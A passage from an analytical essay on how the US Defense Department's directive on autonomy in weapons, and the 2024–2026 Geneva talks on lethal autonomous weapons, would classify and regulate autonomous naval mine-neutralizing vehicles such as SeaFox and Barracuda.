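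The directive also excludes unguided munitions, which supports this reading. If excluding a weapon exempted the systems that attack it, a gun that automatically shoots down unguided rockets would be exempt too. Yet the directive has special provisions for weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, and rockets are an obvious target for those weapons.

The Navy could argue more convincingly that a neutralizer is a disposal tool, like a diver's demolition charge, and not a weapon system. The directive leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. However, a SeaFox C is a guided vehicle with a warhead, and the directive covers force against objects as well as people. The rest of this analysis assumes that neutralizers are weapon systems. The directive does not name any minehunting equipment, so this analysis infers from its wording how it applies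 to each vehicle.

### SeaFox on its cable

The operator of a SeaFox C steers it through an optical fibre, looks at the mine and fires. If an optical fibre counts as a wire, the vehicle is a manually guided munition, and neither the directive nor the standard of human judgment applies to it, though the vehicle already works under an operator's control.

SeaFox and Archerfish can also steer themselves for part of the run. The directive doesn't specify how much automatic steering a munition can have before it stops being "manually guided". If these vehicles have too much to qualify, they are semi-autonomous, because the operator still chooses which object to destroy.

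Neither answer would require a senior review, but they differ on testing, because the directive requires realistic tests of semi-autonomous weapons against an enemy who adapts. The Navy declared Archerfish ready before completing an operational test, which suggests that written testing requirements are not always followed.

### Barracuda with an operator approving each shot

Barracuda steers itself to the object, so the exclusion for manually guided munitions almost certainly does not cover it. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator approved each shot. The definition allows its software to find the object and keep the vehicle hovering beside it, and the operator would decide whether to engage.

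Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review if the department doesn't intend them to work autonomously in any mode. Captain George's statement that the Navy did not plan to use Barracuda autonomously fits this condition closely. The exemption depends on how the Navy intends to use the vehicle, even if the technology is capable of more autonomy. Just Security describes a similar case, the Altius aerial drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril markets the drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive has said that an operator must approve each attack.

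However, the Department of Defense requires senior approval for weapons that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. SIGURD has both modes, so it would probably need that approval before an American force could field it, even if crews planned to approve most shots themselves. Vatn can keep testing it in the meantime, because "fielding" does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

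The 2012 version also required semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. This rule would have applied to Barracuda, which an uncrewed boat launches, but the 2023 version omits it. The omission may matter little in practice, since a weapon meant to pick new targets after losing its link would no longer be semi-autonomous. However, the old rule set a design requirement, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers only to what the weapon "is intended" to do.

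### A list of contacts approved in advance

One arrangement falls between these and full autonomy, and it resembles a helicopter crew working through a commander's list. A commander might study the sonar survey and approve the destruction of 12 numbered contacts. A separate Barracuda would then go to each position and explode without sending anyone a picture.

This might still count as semi-autonomous. The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, and excludes a general class or type of target. Twelve numbered contacts seem to meet that definition, but "any mine in the northern lane" is a class.

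If this reading is right, the Navy could remove the camera check without turning Barracuda into an autonomous weapon, because the definition depends on who selects the target and sets no standard for the evidence. Without the check, nobody would have seen any of the objects, and some would probably be rocks. The commander would still have to exercise appropriate judgment, but an officer short of time could argue that studying the sonar survey was enough.

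The vehicle must also find the objects that the commander selected. Under the directive, homing weapons count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view. That would be hard to achieve at contact 27, which has two echoes.

Mines that move raise a related problem. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. The same question arises when a moored mine breaks loose after the survey. The commander selected the mine at its earlier position, and a vehicle searching for it might mistake another object for it.

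### Barracuda firing by itself

A Barracuda that attacked anything it identified as a mine inside an approved area would be an autonomous weapon, because the approval would cover only a class of target and the vehicle would choose the individual objects.

The directive has a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of its four questions is yes, the project can go ahead under the ordinary purchasing rules. The answers below are all inferences, some stronger than others.

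| Question on the chart | Inferred answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No | The new mode would let the vehicle select mines, and no earlier approval is public |
| Does it defend crewed ships or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, with an operator supervising? | Almost certainly no | A mine that has lain in a channel for weeks is not such an attack |
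| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with an operator supervising? | Probably no | Its main purpose is to open a lane for other ships |
| Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects? | No | It carries an explosive charge |

The third answer is the easiest to dispute. The Navy could claim that exemption because it does not mention time-critical attacks and because destroying nearby mines would protect the uncrewed boat that launched the vehicle. The Navy would then have to show that an operator could step in before the vehicle caused unacceptable damage, which is doubtful over a slow underwater link. The classification would also be odd, because the system's purpose is to clear a strait for tankers.

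The answer to the fourth question might be yes for an influence sweep, if it counts as a weapon, because it sends out only magnetic and acoustic signals. The directive could therefore treat a sweep more leniently than an autonomous neutralizer, which fits the practical difference between them.

If all four answers are no, Barracuda would go to senior review. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development. Since the Navy is already developing a version with an operator, this presumably refers to formal development of the autonomous version. A second review would follow before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

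The reviewers have to check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, which here would include divers, cables and pipelines. The Department of Defense also requires realistic tests that allow for enemy action, so the Navy should test the vehicle against dummy mines. A trial in familiar water against familiar types of mine, like the one for Knifefish off Boston, would not be enough. Lawyers also have to review the weapon. If the officials approved the vehicle only against near-surface mines, a later version for bottom mines would probably need a new review, because the earlier approval does not cover a substantial change in the targets or the surroundings.

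The directive deals less well with missed mines, the mistake that matters most in minehunting. Its main safety concern is unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. That covers destroying a gas pipe but not missing a live mine. Reviewers must also consider whether the weapon is reliable and effective, so they could still catch a high miss rate, but they would need to ask for that figure specifically.

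The officials can also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review for urgent military need. Mines in the Strait of Hormuz would be a strong case for a waiver, but a mistake there could damage a pipeline or sink a tanker. The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

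### The update due in September 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

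The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide, although the department may have issued an update without publishing it.

Just Security argues that the update should clarify how tightly a commander has to define a specific target group. In minehunting, that could determine whether a list of sonar contacts qualifies. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether enemies might try to provoke accidents with autonomous weapons. For example, an enemy could lay a dummy mine against a seabed cable in waters where a neutralizer fires by itself.

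### The Geneva talks

The directive binds only the US Department of Defense. Governments have discussed international rules for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible instrument. At the last session, its chair told delegates that their task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2026). The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target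 without intervention.

Despite the word "lethal", this definition could cover a machine that destroys mines, because it refers to "a target" without saying that the target has to be a person. A Barracuda could fit the definition if it fired by itself, but not if it had to wait for approval.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarizes a later, more detailed draft from July 2026 in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It calls for human judgment and control, for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons that identify and select targets with adequate reliability. Delegates could still amend this text before the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, a date given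 by a second United Nations (2026) transcript.

The next step was a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, states that before it, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, wanted a strict mandate to negotiate, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of them. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, and Britain did not back the fifty states' statement.

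The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November and ended in a compromise. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 2028 as the target date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the better case on timing, because the parties already had a detailed text and gave themselves two more years without committing to binding rules.

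### What the competing positions would mean for a machine that attacks only mines

One of two additions the ICRC wants in the draft would ban autonomous weapons that target people, including any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. This ban would allow a neutralizer that looks only for mines, even though it might kill a diver by mistake, but not the same vehicle programmed to attack enemy divers.

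The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives "by nature". The ICRC's examples are missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, which a weapon might strike after the bus has returned to ordinary service. An enemy's sea mine seems to belong with the missiles and tanks, since it has no civilian use to return to.

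This makes mines unusually suitable targets under the ICRC's reasoning. But that reasoning concerns objects whose status changes, and a neutralizer is more likely to misidentify an object that was never a military objective, such as a gas pipe. The draft's requirements for testing and reliability would have to address that risk. Neither of the ICRC's additions would require a person to approve each shot.

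Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to support a mandate for a new binding protocol at the November conference, and to consider another procedural route if consensus failed. Campaigners generally also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and "meaningful human control" over the rest. The effect on neutralizers would depend on how a treaty defined control. If control meant approving each target, Barracuda would have to keep its operator. If it meant only choosing the area, the time and the type of target, a navy could let the vehicle fire by itself on a well-surveyed stretch of seabed.

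Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely favours letting states impose their own controls in line with the law of war, which would leave the decision to each navy. For the US Navy, the main control specific to autonomy would then be Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Russia's resistance to binding rules would have much the same effect, but there is no assurance that its navy has a comparable review.

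France and Germany are home to the makers of K-Ster and SeaFox, so their support for negotiations might eventually affect their own industries. But it doesn't show how they would treat neutralizers, because a government can consistently support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and still allow autonomous vehicles to destroy mines.

These positions all fit wartime clearance better than the disposal of old mines. The law of war governs attacks in armed conflict, and it is hard to see what a "military objective" would mean for the old British mines in the Fehmarn Belt. A rule on autonomous weapons also would not settle whether a navy may clear mines in another country's waters, which was the issue in the Corfu Channel.

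There is no clear sign that any state has raised mine clearance in the talks. Neither the ICRC's paper nor the ABC News report on the conference mentions it. A delegate may well have brought it up in one of the group's sessions, which took ten days in 2026 alone. A state that wanted to protect automated clearance could propose an exemption for machines that attack only mines. Other governments would then probably ask how often the software mistakes something else for a mine.
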